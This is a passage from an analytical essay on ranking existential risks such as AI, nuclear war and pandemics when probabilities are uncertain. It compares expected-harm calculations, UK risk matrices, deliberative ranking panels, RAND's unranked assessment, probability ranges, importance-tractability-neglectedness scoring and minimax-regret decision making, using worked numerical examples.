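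Experts and superforecasters agreed more about where to spend a little extra money than about how likely each risk was. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters may have thought that work on AI was short of funds. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answer.

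## Methods for ranking risks when probabilities are unknown

People can therefore disagree about the probabilities and still agree on where to spend the next dollar. Governments, companies and donors have several methods for making decisions when risks are disputed. Every method relies on human judgement to estimate the probabilities, choose the scenarios or list the options, and errors usually come from that judgement.

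### Probability times harm

The simplest method is to multiply the estimated probability of each catastrophe by the harm it would do, then rank the results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that 45% of the sources they reviewed on existential risk, including every source on AI, based their probabilities at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments.

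A comparison of ten methods for estimating unknown probabilities found none that was best overall. Using a model doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that experiments on flu viruses would start a pandemic, using the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would fail to contain it. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

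Combining several people's forecasts adds another difficulty, because the result can depend on whether the median is taken before or after multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one forecaster is sure that advanced AI will arrive but sees only a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. A second sees a 1% chance that it arrives but is sure it would then cause one, and a third gives 50% to both. The median for each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the forecasters' own overall probabilities of catastrophe are 1%, 1% and 25%, so their median is 1%.

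Ranking by expected harm also requires a common unit of harm. Counting deaths works fairly well for war, but deciding how many deaths are as bad as a century of dictatorship is a value judgement that forecasting can't settle. Polarisation is even harder to rank because most of its harm comes through other risks, so its rank depends on how harm is divided between causes.

A more fundamental problem with ranking risks by expected loss is that a tiny probability of a vast harm can outweigh everything else. Suppose 10²⁰ people could live in the future, and a far-fetched disaster has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing all those lives. The expected loss is ten billion lives, so this disaster outranks a war that is certain to kill a billion people. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can put it at the top of the ranking, because no evidence could show that one in ten billion was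 too high.

Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a certain threshold, but the threshold is arbitrary and the result depends on how people divide up the risks. A one-in-a-thousand danger can be described as a million separate dangers of about one in a billion each, and a rule that ignores each of them ignores the whole danger. Giving less weight to future people would also shrink the numbers, but it is odd to choose a moral view because it makes a calculation easier to accept.

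This objection is weak against AI risk as a whole, since even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial exercise put that risk at 0.12%. It is stronger against claims about particular projects. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, the calculation could rank it above saving a thousand people for certain, even though nobody can measure an effect that small.

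### Whether existential risks need numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that most existing estimates are poor but think researchers must keep producing them. Money and effort are limited, and some technologies reduce one risk while increasing another, so people have to compare the sizes of risks. To improve the estimates, Beard and colleagues recommend questioning experts more carefully, for example with the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used to survey AI specialists.

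Careful questioning can lead experts to reconsider a claim that something is impossible, or to give a reason for it that others can examine. In a study by David Manheim, specialists in infectious disease were asked about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim then challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not and asked what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health services would always stop the disease in time.

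Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to their review in a paper summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum's first point is that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without also studying its severity:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severe enough, if the event happens)

The risk from nuclear war depends on the chance of a war and the chance that civilisation collapses afterwards. Most of the studies in the review estimate only the chance of a war. The chance of collapse can matter far more, and it is the main reason Ord's estimate for nuclear war is so low.

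Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were generally the hardest to use. Good numerical estimates therefore take a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if they could change a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no disadvantages is good whatever the size of the risk. Many officials make decisions about risk without such estimates anyway, and they may learn more from the reasoning behind an estimate than from the number itself.

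Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that even if there is a trade-off between the quality of estimates and the ease of producing them, researchers could easily improve both. In their own ratings, for example, giving more weight to forecasters with better records was harder than running a simple survey but scored no better on any criterion. Researchers could also explain their reasoning and state their uncertainty with almost no extra effort. Beard and colleagues think many avoid this because they fear looking less credible.

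Baum is right about actions with no disadvantages, but most major AI policies have some. Slowing AI down might delay treatments that would save millions of lives, so a government considering it needs at least a rough idea of the size of the danger. A hotline between nuclear powers costs little and would be worth having on almost any estimate of the risk of war, so a government can fund one without first estimating that risk.

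### Matrices and reasonable worst cases

The British government uses a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Its National Risk Register, the public version of an internal assessment, works roughly as follows:

1. The department responsible for a risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, this is the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely variations.
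2. The department estimates the chance that this scenario happens at least once during the assessment period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page for the 2023 edition gives five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%.
3. It assesses the scenario's impact in seven broad categories and gives an overall score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).
4. The two scores place the risk in one of 25 cells.

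According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the shared rule about scenarios prevents officials from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. But the rule depends on the word "plausible", and most of the disagreement about AI is over what is plausible. Someone who finds an AI takeover plausible will score AI as a possible end to civilisation, while someone who doesn't will score a large cyberattack instead.

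The rule also makes the size of the risk from war hard to judge. On Clauset's figures, each step up in severity increases the expected deaths, so there is no obvious severity to choose as the worst case. An official who chooses a regional war will estimate a smaller risk than one who chooses a world war, even if they agree on how often wars of each size happen.

The grid creates errors of its own. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose it uses the British likelihood bands and gives the same impact score to anything that kills between one and ten million people. A 4.9% chance of nine million deaths would rank below a 5.1% chance of 1.1 million because it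 falls in a lower likelihood band, even though it has about 441,000 expected deaths, compared with about 56,000 for the other.

Cox found that a matrix can do worse than chance if the more probable risks tend to be less severe. Suppose a matrix measures probability and harm from 0 to 1, calling each "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it, and that the two add up to 0.75 for every risk on the list.

| Probability | Harm | Rating | Expected harm |
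|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium (one high, one low) | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low (both low) | 0.141 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium (one high, one low) | 0.090 |

The risk with the lowest rating is the largest of the three. Every risk on this list rated "low" is larger than every risk rated "medium", so the matrix ranks all of these pairs incorrectly, while a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly. Catastrophes often follow this kind of pattern, since small wars and pandemics are much more common than enormous ones.

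A matrix also puts very different risks in the same band. McAleese cites Ord's estimate that an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Ord's figure for nuclear war is a thousand times higher, but both would fall in the British register's lowest band.

The register has also handled some of the four risks separately. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the 2025 register called AI a "chronic" risk, and that the government assessed such long-term challenges in a different document (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The science department has its own register of AI risks, which includes loss of control. Separate documents may suit the officials who deal with each subject, but they make AI harder to compare with a pandemic or a war. The 2026 register does cover more political dangers. According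 to ThreatCluster's *Government updates UK's National Risk Register with cyber war*, it has seven new risks, including interference in democratic processes.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend that AI companies use risk matrices to compare and prioritise risks, but they also say that the ten techniques they review won't be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. A matrix is probably most useful for starting a discussion, since each department has to write down a scenario that others can criticise, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget.

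### Ranking by informed panels

Informed panels can rank risks without reducing each one to two scores. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, designed a procedure in which experts define the risks, decide which characteristics matter, and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet so that readers can compare them. Groups of ordinary citizens or officials then study the sheets and rank the risks in structured discussions.

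In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested their method on 218 risk managers, using an invented middle school with 22 health and safety risks. Participants judged each risk as a whole and ranked the risks by their separate characteristics. The two approaches gave reasonably consistent results. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, though they did not always agree about which characteristics mattered most.

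This suggests that people with different values can sometimes agree on how to rank risks. But agreement and consistency were lower for a set of risks that the researchers call "high-variance". Advanced AI and nuclear war, whose outcomes range from no harm to the end of civilisation, are probably more like that set than like the ordinary dangers of a school.

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security applied a version of the method to threats that cross the country's borders, from terrorism and drugs to diseases and invasive species. The aim was to agree on which threats stood out from the rest, which is easier than agreeing on a complete ranking and often just as useful.

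For AI, the hard part would be writing the summary sheet. Experts can look up how many pupils die in bus accidents, but informed people disagree enormously about the existential risk from AI. If one side wrote the sheet, the panel would mostly repeat that side's opinion. If the sheet gave both sides' figures, the panel would have to settle a dispute that forecasters could not resolve. The experts would also have to decide whether a coup carried out with AI belonged on the sheet for AI or for authoritarian rule.

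### An assessment without a ranking

In 2022, the US Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks. The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers chose not to rank these six risks by probability.

They give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, they would have little confidence in any estimate for many of these risks, even from experts, because the evidence is so thin. Second, the risks arise in such different ways that a list of probabilities would be more misleading than useful. Geologists can estimate that a super-eruption happens about once in 15,000 years, while estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to over 80%. Listing the two together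 would make them look equally reliable.

Willis and colleagues instead ask how each danger could happen, what it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They count four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed few people but brought civil society to a halt could therefore qualify as a catastrophe. These criteria suit authoritarian rule and polarisation much better than a count of deaths does, but neither is among the six dangers they were legally required to assess.

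The resulting chart plots the quality of the evidence against the geographical reach of the harm, to match each danger with a way of managing it. Scientists understand small asteroids well and the damage from one would be local, so ordinary emergency planning is enough. AI that pursues the wrong goals could affect the whole world and the evidence about it is poor, so governments need research, new institutions and plans they can change as they learn more.

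This approach shows differences that a ranking would miss. Governments can prepare to recover from a nuclear war by storing food and medicine, but the entry for response and recovery under AI is "not applicable", because nobody knows what people would be recovering from. That is a good reason for work on AI to focus more on prevention, whichever danger is larger.

Willis and colleagues describe the risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics with the same word, "increasing", and say that the uncertainty about AI is too great to determine how much its risk is increasing. These descriptions offer little help to a legislator who has money to address only one of the four.

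Some researchers doubt that anyone can even list the relevant disasters. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not thought of many of the risks from the most advanced AI, and so cannot assign them probabilities. People also tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", in which analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios. This should produce a longer list, though nobody could tell whether it was complete.

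### Ranges in place of single numbers

Someone who can't choose between a probability of 1% and 10% can give both numbers as a range. *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) examines a version of this called imprecise probabilities, in which the chances for and against an event don't have to add up to 100%. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about how well people adapt to new environments might support a 30% chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% chance that it doesn't. The remaining 60% is assigned to neither outcome because the evidence doesn't settle it.

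The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also rates likelihood separately from confidence. It can call an outcome unlikely and add that it has little confidence in that judgement because the evidence is poor or experts disagree. This distinction is especially useful for AI. Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate doesn't make the event improbable.

When expected harms are estimated as ranges, one risk clearly ranks above another only if its lowest estimate is higher than the other's highest. On the assumptions used earlier, expected deaths over a century are between 19 million and 3.2 billion for full-scale nuclear war and between 80 million and 800 million for AI. AI's range lies entirely inside the range for nuclear war, so this test can't rank them.

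When a risk's probability is unknown, reporting a wide range is honest, and better than leaving the risk out because nobody can measure it. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs reasonably reliable probabilities, and that ignoring catastrophes such as runaway AI could seriously distort the analysis. An official who omits such a catastrophe in effect assigns it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a wide range.

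But people also have to choose the ends of the range, and most are overconfident. According to Beard and colleagues, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty fairly reliably, but few of those who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had this training.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often rank problems by how much good an extra dollar would do. They multiply three things:

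- importance, or how much risk would disappear if the problem were completely solved
- tractability, or how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve
- neglectedness, or how large a percentage increase one extra dollar represents

Suppose AI carries 10 points of risk and receives $200 million a year, while a second problem carries 2 points and receives $10 million. Suppose also that a 10% increase in resources would solve 0.5% of either problem. An extra $1 million would then increase the AI budget by 0.5% and remove 0.0025 points of risk. Spent on the second problem, the same amount would increase the budget by 10% and remove 0.01 points, four times as much, even though that problem is a fifth as large.

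The method corrects the common mistake of assuming that the biggest problem must be the best one to work on. However, it needs more guesses than a simple ranking of risks, and their errors multiply, so if each of the three numbers is three times too high, the answer is 27 times too high. In this example, AI would come first if it were slightly over four times as tractable, and nobody knows the tractability of alignment that precisely.

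Such scores are also very hard to check. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, notes that simple scoring systems can outperform intuition if people test the systems' predictions against reality. Nobody can test a score for preventing extinction this way.

A problem's neglectedness score depends on how broadly the problem is defined, because a crowded field such as democracy can have neglected parts. The method also usually assumes that the first dollars do the most good, which is wrong if a project is useless below a certain size. A treaty, for example, might be useless if it had too few inspectors to catch cheating.

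Funding projects from the top of a ranked list until the money runs out could produce a bad set of projects, even if the scores were perfect. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, criticises this practice because the projects' benefits are often related. Suppose a donor can afford two of three projects. Two are AI safety tests that would each remove 4 points of risk, but only 4.5 together because they catch mostly the same faults. The third is a peace project that would remove 2 points. Funding the two top-ranked AI tests would remove 4.5 points, while funding one test and the peace project would remove 6. Cox recommends choosing the best combination, much as an investor chooses a portfolio.

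### A decision that works in several futures

Robust decision making starts with the options and looks for one that does acceptably well whatever happens. Analysts test each option in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change it to guard against them and test it again. They don't need to agree first on how probable each future is. RAND's assessment recommends this kind of approach, and Robert Lempert, who helped write the standard definition of deep uncertainty, worked on that assessment.

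In an invented example, a government can spend a fixed budget entirely on AI safety, spend it entirely on peace and democracy, or split it between the two. Either AI advances quickly and people control it poorly, or it advances slowly. The table shows how many percentage points of catastrophic risk each option removes in each future, and the option's maximum regret.

| | Fast, poorly controlled AI | Slow AI | Maximum regret |
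|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Peace and democracy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Split | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Regret is how many fewer points an option removes than the best option in the same future. If AI is fast, the best option removes 4 points, so spending everything on peace and democracy has a regret of 3. If AI is slow, the best option removes 2 points, so spending everything on AI safety has a regret of 1.5. The split has a regret of at most 1, although it is not the best option in either future. A government that follows the minimax regret rule, which selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, will choose the split.

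Expected value gives a similar answer over a wide range of opinions. If *p* is the chance of fast, poorly controlled AI, the expected reductions are:

- AI safety: 0.5 + 3.5*p*
- peace and democracy: 2 − *p*
- split: 1.5 + 1.5*p*

Peace and democracy is the best option if *p* is below 20%, the split is best from 20% to 50%, and AI safety is best above 50%. Two officials who put *p* at 25% and 45% should therefore both choose the split, without having to settle which of them is right or whether AI or war is the larger danger. A good decision may need only enough agreement to rule out the worse options, rather than a full ranking.

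The result depends partly on the assumption that the first money spent in each field removes more risk than later money, which is reasonable if people do the most valuable work first. Under this assumption, the split removes more risk than the average of the other two options, which is 2.5 points if AI is fast and 1.25 if it is slow. If the split achieved only the average, no value of *p* would give it a higher expected value than both other options.

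The split does fairly well in a third future, where people control fast AI but a would-be dictator uses it to take power. Suppose AI safety work makes this future 1 point worse because it makes the dictator's systems more obedient, while peace and democracy work makes it 3 points better and the split makes it 1 point better. Across the three futures, the maximum regret is then 4 for AI safety, 3 for peace and democracy and 2 for the split. The government might still want to spend some of the split's AI money on systems that refuse illegal orders.

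Minimax regret has serious weaknesses as a general rule. It ignores probability, so it would select the split even if fast AI were 99% certain. Adding an option that nobody will choose can also change its answer. Suppose a crash programme would remove 5 points in the fast future and nothing in the slow one, and the government again considers only those two futures. The programme's maximum regret is 2, so the rule rejects it. But the programme raises the best available result in the fast future, against which regret is measured. The split's maximum regret therefore rises to 2 while that of AI safety stays at 1.5, so the rule now selects AI safety.

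Analysts still have to make judgements about probability when they choose which futures to test. If they included every disaster they could imagine, the most outlandish one could decide the result, just as a tiny probability of a vast harm can dominate an expected-value calculation. A critic raised a similar objection in a discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*. The respondent conceded that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary and that wildly unrealistic worst cases don't help, but argued that there are better ways to find relevant scenarios than guessing. This defence is fair, because it is easier to decide whether a future is worth considering than whether its probability is 2% or 10%. But the choice still requires judgement, and someone who considers an AI takeover impossible will want to leave it out.

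### Why people may still need an order

Officials who accept all this must still set priorities. Each department has a fixed budget, a parliament can pass only so many laws in a session, and a president who receives twenty urgent briefings will read only a few. Attention is especially hard to divide, because a leader who tries to follow every danger closely will understand none of them well.

These pressures make it necessary to rank actions, but that ranking need not match the ranking of risks. A parliament can vote on an AI safety law before a defence bill because the AI law is ready, cheap and urgent, without deciding that AI is more dangerous than war. Willis and colleagues also point out that some measures, such as making society more resilient, help against many dangers at once. Such a measure can come first even if nobody agrees which danger is greatest.

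A more serious objection is that choosing the split required numbers that nobody has. How many points of risk a peace programme removes is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of war. But the conclusion can hold even if some of these numbers are badly wrong. With the other figures unchanged, the split has the smallest maximum regret as long as it removes more than 2.5 points if AI is fast and more than 0.5 if it is slow. A government would need to know only that the split works moderately well in both futures.

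Some people can't split their effort between risks. A young researcher may achieve less by spending half a career in each of two fields than by spending a whole career in one. But the researcher can look at how others have divided their effort and join the field that has too few people. This requires a view about the best overall division of effort, though not necessarily about which danger is largest.

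Comparing the risks themselves is hardest to avoid when reducing one danger increases another. For example, putting all advanced AI under a single government agency might make humans losing control of AI less likely but a permanent dictatorship more likely. A partial version of this policy might not reduce either danger by much. Whoever decides has to judge, at least roughly, which of the two is worse.
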